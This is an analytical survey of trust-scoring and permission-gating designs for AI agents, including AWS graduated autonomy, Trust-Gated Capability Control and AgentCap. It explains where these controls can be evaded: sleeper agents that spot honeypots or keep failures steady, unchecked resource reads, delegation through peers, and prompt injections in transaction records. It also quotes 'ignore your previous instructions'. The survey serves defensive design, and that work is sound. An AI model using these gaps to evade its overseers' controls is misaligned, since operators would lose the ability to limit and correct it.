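Friedman and Resnick concluded that where people can freely take new names, newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a record. They saw this as a loss to the community, because most of these newcomers may be honest. They proposed that a trusted authority instead issue each person a single pseudonym that could not be replaced. A verified sponsor comes fairly close to this if the operator keeps records by sponsor.

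Under the calibration guide's limits, an agent that starts at 300 needs at least four days to reach 500, and the observation period extends this to a week. Until then, it may only be able to read. That may be acceptable for an agent that runs for a year, but one created for a ten-minute task would never leave Ring 3. A clean record of reading would also be weak evidence that an agent can write safely. Letting successive copies share a record would help short-lived agents, but one copy's failure would then restrict all the others.

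Microsoft does not appear to have published how often the toolkit restricts honest agents or how many tasks they complete with it. It does publish speeds, such as an average of 268 microseconds for the hypervisor's full sequence of operations. These show that the checks add little delay, but not whether their decisions are right. The independent overview cites benchmarks in which no policy violations got through, but that figure does not count refusals of legitimate actions. A useful test would run honest agents on ordinary tasks with and without the toolkit, as Li and colleagues did for DynaTrust.

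## Amazon's graduated autonomy: earning and losing permissions

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a 2026 post on the architecture blog of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, describes a design in which agents earn permissions through sustained good performance and lose them when performance declines. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in testing, whereas Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about where a new agent starts. AWS offers the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template and reports no measured outcomes. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation since, so the best way to estimate the design's likely effects is to calculate them from its rules and look at tests of similar rules.

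### Five dimensions and a safety floor

The trust score runs from 0 to 100 and covers an agent's last 50 actions. It is a weighted average of five dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether the agent's completed tasks match the expected results |
| Safety | 20% | Whether it respects boundaries and keeps to its permitted tools, and whether adversarial content turns up |
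| Consistency | 20% | How closely its use of tools matches its past pattern |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasons well before acting and follows the guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoids needless retries and wasted resources |

The score then determines the permission tier. The last column follows from AWS's rule that an agent needs a score five points above the bottom of a tier's range to enter that tier.

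| Tier | Score range | Permissions | Score needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Reading and listing only, with two tools visible | None |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Writing as well, with human approval for high-risk actions | 46 |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Executing and modifying, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with audits only afterwards | 96 |

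Suppose an agent scores 95 on everything except safety, where it scores 60. Its trust score is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 60 = 88, which is in the trusted range. Even with a safety score of zero, its total would be 76. AWS therefore also sets a minimum safety score, or floor, and demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its total. Microsoft's five-component score has the same weakness but relies on one-off penalties to correct it.

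AWS does not give a value for the floor, although the choice matters more than any of the weights. The agent in the example would keep its permissions with a floor of 50 but lose them with a floor of 70. It is also unclear whether the floor blocks promotion. If it only triggers demotion, the agent drops to the supervised tier with a score of 88, well above the 76 it needs to be promoted straight back.

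### Slow promotion and fast demotion

To be promoted, an agent must keep its score above the entry threshold for the entire window. If each promotion takes a fresh window and agents climb one tier at a time, an agent needs at least 150 actions to reach full access. An agent is demoted as soon as its score reaches the bottom of the tier's range, safety drops below its floor, or the software detects a prompt injection.

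The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. If a supervised agent's score goes from 70 to 72, 69, 73 and back to 70, a single boundary at 71 would change its permissions four times, perhaps halfway through updating a set of records. Under AWS's rule, the agent stays supervised because its score never reaches 76. A trusted agent that falls to 70 loses its tier, and scores between 71 and 75 do not restore it.

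Promotion alone can lower an agent's score enough to trigger demotion. An agent's consistency score falls when its tool use departs from its past pattern, and an agent that has just gained new tools will presumably start using them. If it entered the trusted tier with a total score of 76, a 25-point fall in consistency would lower that total to 71, the point of demotion. AWS does not mention any allowance for this.

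Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that also promoted slowly and demoted quickly, using 100 artificial records of an agent's condition and no real agents. The policy cut an agent's authority at once if its score, on a scale from −0.2 to 0.8, fell by more than 0.10 in one step. It raised authority by one level only after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the boundary, a margin comparable to AWS's five points. A second policy required three consecutive readings before either raising or lowering authority.

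Each simulated agent was in poor condition for 20 steps. When the decline was sudden, agents had more authority than their condition justified for an average of 0.8 of those steps under the fast-demotion policy and 9.8 under the second policy. When the same decline took ten steps, the averages were 18.2 under the fast-demotion policy and 10.3 under the second. No single step's drop was large enough to trigger a fast demotion, so the fast-demotion policy did slightly worse than never changing an agent's authority.

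AWS's design avoids that failure because it demotes an agent whose score reaches the bottom of the range, however slowly it got there. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a similar rule to their policy but have not tested it. But AWS's rolling window creates a different delay by turning a sudden decline into a gradual one. AWS does not explain how it combines individual actions into scores. If it takes a simple average, one completely unsafe action would lower a perfect safety score to 98 and the total by 0.4 points, and a trusted agent with a steady 95 that suddenly started scoring 50 on every action would keep its tier for another 26 actions. A high safety floor would shorten this delay only if the bad actions were unsafe, not merely wrong.

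The gap also delays honest agents' recovery. In the simulation, a recovering agent waited an average of 9.2 steps to regain any authority when the gap was 0.03, and 12.6 steps when it was 0.07.

Only the injection rule acts on a single event. The detector looks for known injection phrases in the agent's tool calls, and when it finds one, it blocks the call and lowers the agent's score. It will miss attacks that use new wording, and it may lower the score of an agent that was only quoting a known phrase. For example, a support agent could lose its tier for copying a customer's complaint into a ticket if the complaint contained "ignore your previous instructions", and a customer who knew this could include the phrase on purpose to get the agent demoted.

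### Enforcement outside the agent

The injection detector is one of several quick checks that run inside the agent's own process. AWS also provides a separate service, AgentCore Gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against the operator's rules. This rule-checking layer became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

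Operators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access control. As AWS explains, Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent may refund less than $500, but never more than 90 days after the order. The Gateway refuses a $450 refund on a 120-day-old order because the forbid rule matches, even though the permit rule does too.

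This makes demotion simple, because the software doesn't have to find and remove every permission the agent has collected. It puts the agent back on probation by adding a rule that forbids writing, executing and deleting, and promotes it by removing that rule. In an emergency, an operator can add one rule that forbids everything, which typically takes effect within seconds.

The Gateway also hides forbidden tools. When an agent asks which tools exist, it receives only those that the rules could allow in some circumstances, so an agent on probation may never learn that a deletion tool exists. The Gateway can still refuse a call to a listed tool because, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, it checks details such as the size of a refund only when the agent makes the call. Hiding tools works less well after a demotion, since the agent may remember a tool's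 name from earlier in the session. A prompt injection can also supply the name, but in either case the Gateway will refuse a call to a forbidden tool.

These controls cover only traffic that passes through the Gateway, so an agent that can reach a database by another route bypasses them. Agents connect to the Gateway through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that distinguishes tools from "resources", which are data an agent can read. Even within the Gateway, AWS applies the rules only to tools and always allows agents to read resources, so an agent on probation could read the salary table if an operator published it as a resource. Providing the table through a tool would let a rule check who is asking.

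When agents delegate tasks, AWS applies the lowest tier in the chain. If an agent on probation asks a trusted agent to delete a file, the request counts as coming from an agent on probation, and the Gateway refuses it. This covers a case that Microsoft's toolkit misses, since the toolkit's limits apply to agents that another agent creates but not to requests between existing peers. However, one new agent can block the work of trusted agents. If a trusted planner sends its instructions to a trusted coder through a new agent that only edits the wording, the coder can no longer write files. The rule also depends on recognising delegation. If an agent on probation tells a trusted agent "that file is out of date", it hasn't made a request, but the trusted agent may delete the file on its own authority.

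### Planted tests

Some of the evidence for the score comes from what AWS calls honeypots, which are artificial tasks with known correct behaviour. The software mixes a small number of them into the agent's ordinary work and checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones. AWS compares tool calls instead of written answers because an agent may word the same correct answer differently each time.

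Planted cases can reveal a decline that ordinary work would hide, for instance if no real customer has recently asked for something the agent should refuse. They have to look genuine, because a sleeper agent that recognises them can behave well until they are over. Requiring steps in a fixed sequence can also count against an honest agent that has done nothing wrong, such as one that checks a customer's identity before looking up the order when the test requires the reverse.

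If safety falls below the floor, the software also reinstalls the last version of the agent that passed its release tests. This works well when a recent change to the instructions caused the problem, but it does little if the cause is a poisoned document, because the old version will read it too.

### An agent that only reads

An agent on probation can build a record of finding the right files, but this is weak evidence that it will not overwrite the wrong one. A sleeper agent could also build such a record easily. Yet a sustained score above 46 gives the agent permission to write, with human approval required only for high-risk actions. The agent therefore makes its first low-risk writes without review, even though it has no history of writing.

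The design has two partial answers. One is a set of release tests, which run whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions. The new version works through prepared tasks in a staging environment, a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Some tasks include prompt injections or requests to steal data, and a single unauthorised tool call in any of these blocks the release. Operators can include writing tasks, so the tests can stop an agent that writes carelessly before it reaches real files, but an agent that writes well still has to start on probation.

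Human approval is the other answer, and it produces evidence about the actions in question. AWS's separate guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, would extend approval to more of these actions, because it recommends that one reviewer approve even low-risk writes. An operator could apply this stricter rule to newly promoted agents and relax it later.

Other designs require evidence of how an agent would use write access before granting it. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), an agent at the "shadow" level drafts actions but never carries them out. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) have a human review every draft, and they promote an agent only if the human has needed to correct it less often and explicitly authorises the promotion. In *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a design for agents that release software, an agent must be right in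 85% of 30 recommendations before it may propose actions for approval. Reviewers must then agree with 90% of 50 actions before it may act alone within narrow limits. Full autonomy requires a 95% success rate over 100 releases with no policy violations.

Having the agent draft changes for review seems the best solution where reviewers have time, since it tests the relevant skill at little risk. AWS's probation tier would need a small change to allow this, because the Gateway hides the writing tools from the agent. An operator would have to add a tool that records a proposed change without making it.

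*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent should not be able to certify its own evidence. It recommends evidence from sources outside the agent's control, such as protected logs, simulated trading records, hidden tests and human review. Part of AWS's compliance score is less independent because it rates the reasoning the agent gives before acting.

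A related problem is that AWS keeps one score for everything an agent does. Its own security staff advise against this in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which recommends expanding autonomy for a particular operation or workflow, not across unrelated tasks. *The Agentic Company OS* attaches trust to skills, so a sales agent can assess potential customers on its own but can only draft its side of a contract negotiation. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, likewise demotes an agent only for the category of incident in which it keeps failing.

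Separate scores would make false restrictions less damaging, since an agent that mishandled refunds could still answer questions about deliveries. They would also take longer to build, because an agent that divided 50 actions equally among ten skills would have only five actions as evidence for each.

### What a rejection means

AWS lowers an agent's maximum safety score when operators reject its proposals. If they have recently rejected 30%, its safety score cannot exceed 70. This hardly affects the total score, so the cap works mainly through the safety floor. An agent with 70 for safety and 95 on everything else would still score 90 overall, and even if operators rejected every proposal, it would score 76, provided its other scores held up.

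A rejection may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a shop tightens its refund policy and nobody updates the agent's instructions. The manager rejects 15 of the next 50 refunds the agent proposes, and the agent's safety score drops to 70 although it followed its instructions exactly. A new manager who turns down anything unfamiliar would also lower the score.

The opposite error, raising the cap when the agent hasn't earned it, is at least as serious. AWS warns that reviewers who face too many requests start approving them by reflex. The cap then rises because reviewers aren't paying attention. Weber and Taneja identify the same weakness in their own promotion rule and recommend occasionally testing reviewers with planted cases. The cap also rests on less evidence as an agent advances, since operators in the top tier review actions only afterwards and have few proposals to reject.

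Recording the reasons for each decision would help with both problems. AWS recommends this, along with showing reviewers the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences, not just the proposed action. An operator could then let only rejections marked "unsafe" lower the safety score, and treat "policy has changed" as a reason to correct the instructions. Weber and Taneja make a similar distinction when an agent's quality scores fall. If the agent has got worse, they restore an earlier version, but if the human's methods or the scoring criteria have changed, they update those instead. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, patterns of human overrides trigger a review that may lead to demotion. This is slower than AWS's automatic cap, but fairer in the refund example.

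Outcomes can show whether the operator was right in only some of these cases. If an approved refund turns out to be fraudulent, the approval was a mistake. But if the operator rejects a refund, nobody may ever find out whether it was legitimate.

### Actions that no score should unlock

AWS's top tier gives an agent full access, with audits only afterwards. This is in tension with the company's other advice, in which it expects some limits to remain for the foreseeable future because certain actions have unacceptable consequences however well an agent has performed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly accepts a high reputation score as grounds for standing permissions only in routine, reversible tasks, and calls for different handling where the stakes are high.

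An operator can add such limits to graduated autonomy without changing the score by writing forbid rules that apply in every tier. A forbid rule overrides any number of permits, so an agent still can't take the forbidden action after a promotion.

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service for checking such rules, on 1 December 2026. Greenlight turns a customer's policies into fixed rules and uses mathematical logic to prove that agents will stay within them. The proof does not use an agent's record. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) says the service also looks for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. For example, it could catch an agent that is allowed both to read salaries and to message outsiders.

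A proof of this kind covers only what the rules forbid. An agent with permission to delete old support tickets can obey every rule and still delete the wrong ones. An operator also needs a record of the agent's work to know how often this happens.

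## Trust-Gated Capability Control: combining several scores into one decision

AWS needs a separate safety floor because a weighted average lets four good scores hide a bad one. *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, by Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, builds the floor into the average by combining each agent's five trust scores so that the total stays close to the lowest. The paper proves that an agent whose facts have become unreliable cannot compensate by behaving agreeably, and in its simulation such an agent loses its permissions after about three steps. But the simulation ran no language model, and the agent seems to lose its permissions so quickly mostly because the threshold is set just below an honest agent's score.

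### Five scores from five checks

The five kinds of trust, called layers, come from *Safe and Scalable Collaboration in Multiagent LLM Systems*, a review by Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026). The layers are factual reliability (which the papers call epistemic), behaviour, keeping to an assigned role, accountability to other agents, and compliance with institutional rules.

At every step, each layer runs a check that the agent either passes or fails. For factual reliability, this might be a calibration probe, which compares the agent's confidence with how often it is right. Other suggestions include a test of whether the agent keeps to its role and an audit of its records. Nipu and colleagues do not build any of these checks.

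The scores are kept separate because an agent can be cooperative and wrong at the same time. If a research agent answers politely and follows every procedure but starts inventing sales figures, a gate based on behaviour alone would leave its permissions unchanged. Keeping the scores separate is also the paper's proposed way to resolve the paradox described by Xu and colleagues, in which more trust means more exposure.

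### Forgetting and a heavier penalty for failure

Each layer's trust score follows the Beta formula, T = a / (a + b), where a and b are running totals of passed and failed checks. The update combines Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor (γ) with a heavier penalty for failure (ω), like DynaTrust's:

- after a pass, a becomes γa + 1 and b becomes γb
- after a failure, a becomes γa and b becomes γb + ω

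In the simulation γ is 0.985 and ω is 3.

If an agent passes a constant share ρ of its checks, each total settles where the amount forgotten per step equals the amount added. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, a settles at 0.9 / 0.015 = 60 and b at 3 × 0.1 / 0.015 = 20, which gives a score of 60 / 80 = 0.75. In general, the steady score is

T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

| Share of checks passed | Steady score with a penalty of 3 |
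|---|---|
| 99% | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.13 |

The score therefore no longer estimates how often the agent is right. A threshold of 0.8 on one layer would exclude an agent that passes 90% of its checks. The penalty also slows recovery. An agent at 0.75 that fails once needs about nine passes in a row to return to that score, and an agent that is 90% reliable averages nine passes per failure.

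The forgetting factor does not affect the steady score, but it determines how quickly the score reaches that value. With a factor of 0.985, old evidence loses half its weight in about 46 steps. Nipu and colleagues describe the delay as logarithmic. It does grow logarithmically with the accuracy required, but it can still last dozens of steps.

No single forgetting factor is right for every agent. Jøsang and Ismail proposed adjusting it to how quickly the agent's behaviour is expected to change. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) examines how the choice of factor affects the error in trust estimates, using a model participant that switches between hidden states, each with its own rate of good conduct. If the participant never switches, forgetting only discards useful evidence. If it switches constantly, forgetting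 does not help either, because the long-run average is the best guess. Forgetting is useful when behaviour stays the same for long periods and then changes, which describes a sleeper agent well. But for very stable participants, the error was also highly sensitive to the factor chosen. With a factor of 0.5, the system can never become more certain about a participant than it was before seeing any evidence.

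Like the basic Beta score, this one does not reflect how much evidence it is based on. The paper also gives no starting totals, so it is unclear how exposed a newcomer would be. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a design that accounts for the amount of evidence. For high-stakes decisions, it uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval instead of the average, so an agent with nine correct results out of ten scores about 0.60 and one with 90 out of 100 scores about 0.83. This penalizes newcomers, but their scores rise as evidence accumulates.

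### Misbehaving at a steady rate

The heavier penalty is an old defence against the on-off attack, in which an attacker alternates good and bad conduct to stay above the threshold. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) recommends making trust fall faster than it rises as a defence against it. Like DynaTrust's penalty, this makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. An agent that deliberately fails one check in ten stays at 0.75 indefinitely, as does an honest agent that makes mistakes at the same rate.

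Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, arrived at the same steady-state formula, also with a penalty of 3, for agents that report each other's rule violations. They then increased the penalty with each false report, from 3 for the first to 6 for the second and 9 for the third. The reputation of any agent that keeps filing false reports therefore eventually falls to zero, however many true ones it files in between. They tested the rule on language models competing for social media engagement, chatbot users and fish. In 10 of 12 settings, it separated good agents from bad ones better than a rule with equal weights did.

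Escalation would be a poor choice for Trust-Gated Capability Control. In Ye and Steinhardt's system, a low reputation only makes an agent's reports count for less, but a gate that used the same formula would eventually lock out every honest agent that sometimes makes mistakes. After 100 checks with ten failures, an agent's score would be about 0.36 and would keep falling.

### From five scores to one

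The combination takes two steps. First, a low score on one layer pulls down the layers that depend on it. If layer ℓ depends on an earlier layer k with strength C, a number from 0 to 1, the software multiplies ℓ's score by

1 − C × (1 − Tₖ)

A layer's effective score is its own score multiplied by a factor for each earlier layer. The factor ranges from 1, when the layer does not depend on the earlier one, to the earlier layer's score, Tₖ, when it depends on it totally. With total dependence, a behavioural score of 0.9 and a factual score of 0.5 give an effective behavioural score of 0.45. The reasoning is that good conduct means less when the agent is acting on false beliefs. Nipu and colleagues make factual reliability a prerequisite for all four other layers.

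The second step combines the effective scores (written T̃) into a composite, using a weighted power mean:

Φ = (α₁T̃₁ᵖ + α₂T̃₂ᵖ + … + α₅T̃₅ᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights α add up to 1. If p were 1, the composite would be the ordinary weighted average. A negative p gives low scores more influence, and as p approaches minus infinity, the composite approaches the lowest score, which is the weakest-link rule. The simulation uses p = −6. With equal weights, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.78 but a composite of 0.39.

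As the system runs, the software keeps a moving average of the share of harmful episodes each layer caused, and gives more weight to layers with a higher share. The paper presents this as an application of Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning which of several options to rely on, and claims Hedge's performance guarantee. However, Hedge uses each option's total over all past steps, while the printed formula uses only the current moving average, which never exceeds 1, so the guarantee does not apply. With the learning rate the paper recommends for 1,000 steps, the weight of a layer that caused every failure would rise from 20% to at most 22%. A chart from the simulation shows weight moving towards the factual layer after it fails, but the paper doesn't give the learning rate used.

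### The grant condition

An agent receives a capability c if it meets two conditions:

Φ ≥ θ_c, and T̃_ℓ ≥ θ_{c,ℓ} for every layer ℓ that the capability requires

An agent can use a capability only if its composite score reaches the capability's threshold and its score on each required layer reaches that layer's threshold. Reading a public file might need a composite of only 0.2, while deleting a customer record might need 0.55 and a minimum score for keeping to the assigned role. The software repeats the test at every step and withdraws the agent's capability token as soon as either condition fails. If any layer's effective score falls below a separate recovery threshold, the software also starts a repair suited to that layer, such as connecting a factually unreliable agent to an outside source of knowledge.

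Operators have to choose all these thresholds themselves and remember that the second condition uses effective scores. An honest agent that scores 0.75 on every layer has an effective role score of only 0.56 if the role layer depends totally on factual reliability, so even a minimum of 0.6 would permanently exclude it.

### The theorem about sleeper agents

In the central theorem, a sleeper agent's behavioural score rises to its maximum while its score on another layer, such as factual reliability, falls to a low value δ. The agent then loses every capability with a threshold above κδ, where κ is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/p. With five equal weights and p = −6, κ is about 1.31.

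Dependence between layers can only lower a score, so the failed layer's effective score is at most δ. A power mean with negative p is at most κ times its lowest input, so the composite is at most κδ. The system therefore refuses any capability with a threshold above κδ. This proof does not use the behavioural score, so raising that score does not help the agent.

The proof does not need the dependence between layers either. Nipu and colleagues state the theorem for a layer on which all the others depend, but the same steps work for any layer, even the last, with every dependence set to zero. The guarantee comes from the power mean alone. It also applies whatever the reason for the low score, so an honest agent can lose its permissions over a faulty check on a single layer just as surely as another agent would for real misconduct.

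Attackers can exploit that. If the accountability score uses other agents' ratings, for example, they can lower it by submitting false ones. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports a simulation in which slander caused almost no false positives as long as the slanderers were a minority. As they approached half the population, nearly all honest agents were misjudged. With an ordinary average over five layers, such an attack would lower the composite score only partly, but a composite designed to follow the weakest layer falls almost as much as the attacked score.

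The theorem assumes that operators set the thresholds, that the dependence between layers is known, and that every layer has a noisy but informative check. The last assumption matters most, because the theorem is about scores and does not cover an agent whose scores are wrong.

A sleeper agent may also have no reason to become unreliable about facts. One that emails the real salary table to an outsider has said nothing false. The role check might catch it, but the update gives every failure the same weight, however serious. If an honest agent starts with a composite score of 0.580 (calculated below), one failed role check lowers the score to 0.574, and it falls below 0.55 only after five failures in a row.

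### The simulation

The simulation follows a single agent and replaces its checks with random draws. For the first 80 steps, the agent passes about 90% of the checks on every layer. After that, its factual reliability drops to 30% while its behavioural reliability stays at 93%. The threshold for the high-risk capability is 0.55. Across 400 random seeds, the software withdrew the capability a mean of 3.1 steps and a median of two steps after the change.

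Nipu and colleagues report that a gate using only the behavioural score would never have withdrawn the capability, but this result was almost certain because they had set the agent's behaviour to remain good. Two further results mainly confirm that the code matches the formulas. The composite stayed within its proven bounds in 20,000 random draws, and the simulated scores differed from the predicted steady scores by an average of 0.007. Li and colleagues, by contrast, tested DynaTrust on language models.

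### How close honest agents come to the threshold

The paper lists preserving capability for honest agents as a goal, but it does not report how often they lose access. The simulation could have shown this, since the agent is honest for the first 80 steps of every run.

The formulas allow an estimate, although the paper leaves out the strength of the dependence and the starting weights. Suppose the weights are equal, the four other layers depend totally on factual reliability and on nothing else, and an honest agent has settled at 0.75 on every layer. Its effective scores are then 0.75 for factual reliability and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for the other four. The composite is

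(0.2 × 0.75⁻⁶ + 0.8 × 0.5625⁻⁶)^(−1/6) ≈ 0.580

This is only 0.03 above the threshold. One failed factual check lowers the composite to 0.558, and a second immediately afterwards lowers it to 0.538, so the agent loses the capability. The agent also loses it if up to four passes come between the two failures. In the long run, an agent that fails 10% of its factual checks is just above the threshold, and one that fails 12% is just below it.

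Weaker dependence would give honest agents more room, but it would also slow down the withdrawal. The following figures use the same assumptions and track the average course of the scores after the agent turns:

| Dependence on factual reliability | Honest agent's composite | Steps until the sleeper falls below 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | About 28 |
| Half | 0.67 | About 18 |
| Total | 0.58 | About 2 |

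Only total or nearly total dependence fits the published average of 3.1 steps. The theorem does not explain that speed, because its bound falls below 0.55 only when the factual score is below 0.42, which takes about 29 steps. The software withdraws the capability quickly because the agent was already close to losing it while still honest. In some of the 400 runs, the agent may have been below the threshold before it became dishonest.

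Ordinary bad luck would then restrict honest agents often. If factual failures are independent and the other four scores stay at 0.75, an honest agent spends about 23% of its steps below the threshold. A lower threshold would help a great deal:

| Threshold | Steps until the sleeper falls below it | Share of steps an honest agent spends below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | About 2 | About 23% |
| 0.50 | About 6 | About 3% |
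| 0.45 | About 11 | Less than 0.1% |

Random failures on the other four layers would make the last column somewhat worse. Still, a threshold of 0.45 looks better for many jobs, since it nearly eliminates these false restrictions in exchange for about nine more steps of exposure. It would be the wrong choice if the agent could wipe a database in one of those steps.

More reliable agents would also solve much of the problem. An honest agent that passes 95% of its checks on every layer has a composite of 0.76, well above 0.55. But making the layers more dependent on each other could make the threshold unreachable. If every layer depended totally on all the layers before it, an agent that scores 0.75 on every layer would have a fifth effective score of 0.75⁵, or 0.24, and its composite could not exceed 0.31.

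### Whether informative checks exist

All these figures assume that the checks record the agent's reliability without error, but the evidence suggests that current checks of factual reliability make many mistakes. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in records of real agents' work, such as an invented tool setting or a misread search result, and asked 14 language models which records contained one. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, where several models did no better than guessing. On ordinary factual texts, the best model reached about 85%. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer ones may do better.

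Suppose a factual check is right 72% of the time, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. An agent that is right 90% of the time then passes only 68% of its checks, and with the penalty of 3, its factual score falls from 0.75 to 0.41. An agent that is right 30% of the time scores 0.19. The check is informative, as the theorem requires, and still separates the two agents, but with a threshold of 0.55 and total dependence, neither would receive the capability. An operator would have to measure how honest agents score with the actual checks and set the threshold from that.

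Asking the agent how confident it is would take less computation, but it may not work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

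Methods that measure a model's uncertainty from its output probabilities have a related weakness. The system in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Entropy was generally higher for false answers than for true ones, but it was low for misconceptions the model had firmly absorbed in training. The simulated sleeper is described as hallucinating confidently, so it is the kind of agent an entropy check would be most likely to let through.

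Lin and colleagues also found that an agent's errors at different steps are related, since each step builds on earlier ones, but the simulation draws every result independently. If an honest agent misreads a table and uses the wrong figure in its next three answers, it fails several factual checks close together. Under the assumptions above, two such failures are enough for it to lose the capability.

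## AgentCap: trust as one condition among several

Trust-Gated Capability Control bases every permission on its trust scores. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds six other conditions, all of which must hold before an agent receives a capability token for a tool call. On two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentCap cut the attack success rate by 12 to 41 percentage points, and to zero with the newer of the two models tested. The trust score probably contributed little to this reduction. It could also hinder honest agents, because a single mistaken penalty blocks bank transfers until the agent has completed 79 normal actions.

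Role-based permissions, which last for the whole session, are an example of ambient authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* contrasts this with capability systems, in which the permission itself specifies the action and the resource. A capability is like a ticket for one seat at one performance, whereas ambient authority is like a staff pass.

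### A bank transfer through seven checks

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay an electrician $200 and gives the account number. In AgentCap's sample banking policy, the agent needs a token for the tool `send_money`. The policy engine issues one only if all of the following are true:

1. The agent is not in the sandbox, where AgentCap puts agents whose trust score has collapsed.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
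3. The recipient's details come from a source that the policy trusts, such as the user's request.
4. The purpose that the agent declares is on the tool's list, which contains paying a bill and sending a payment.
5. The agent's trust score is at least 0.8.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for checking the balance, issued in the same session.
7. The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

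Suppose the agent first reads the account's past transactions, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to send money to an attacker. If the agent obeys, its request can still pass six of the seven checks. The agent is new and has a clean record, it has checked the balance, and it can declare that it is paying a bill, since the model itself supplies the purpose. The request fails only because the attacker's account number appears nowhere except in an untrusted transaction record.

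The electrician's payment passes, and the policy engine signs a token that can be used once and expires after 30 seconds. The token names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared purpose. A separate gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, how many calls remain and whether anyone has revoked the token, then forwards the call to the bank's software. Issuing and verifying a token each take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

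The token's short lifetime limits what an attacker can do with it after the agent's trust falls. Microsoft's handshake, by comparison, stays valid for 15 minutes by default. But AgentCap's token format, as printed, does not include the recipient or the amount, so AgentCap relies on the software around the agent to forward the same details that the policy engine approved, and assumes that an attacker cannot tamper with that software. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a system that computes a fingerprint of the whole approved call and refuses to run the call if anything has changed.

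### Where the recipient's details come from

The third check is the main defence against prompt injection, and it applies to individual parts of a call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a webpage and email the summary to the boss. The webpage has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. A rule that can only block or allow all emails influenced by the webpage would either make the task impossible or let the webpage redirect the email.

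AgentCap's policy lists the sensitive arguments of each tool and labels information sources as trusted or untrusted. It rejects a sensitive argument only if all the support for it comes from untrusted sources. For example, it accepts an account number that appears in both the user's request and a suspicious document.

This rule will also block some legitimate payments. If the user writes "pay the attached invoice", the account number may appear only in the invoice, which is free-form text and therefore untrusted. AgentCap then rejects the transfer and lowers the agent's trust score, even though the agent did what the user asked. An operator could avoid this by having the user confirm the account number, which would then count as trusted.

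The sample policy also protects only the recipient. A hidden instruction that changed the electrician's payment from $200 to $2,000 would pass the third check, because the policy does not list the amount as sensitive. An operator can add the amount to the policy, but has to think of doing so beforehand.

A trusted source can also supply the wrong value. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks the agent to email a manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trustworthy, but the user never asked for that recipient. The researchers built 50 such cases, and a defence that checked only each value's origin let all of them through. AgentCap's declared purposes would not help much here, because "send an email" describes both the right message and the wrong one.

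IntentFlow compares each sensitive value with a record of what the user asked for. It blocked all 50 cases and completed all 50 matching legitimate tasks, though the experimenters supplied correct records of the users' intentions. In another test, where requests named a web service, it completed only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks because it blocks anything it cannot resolve.

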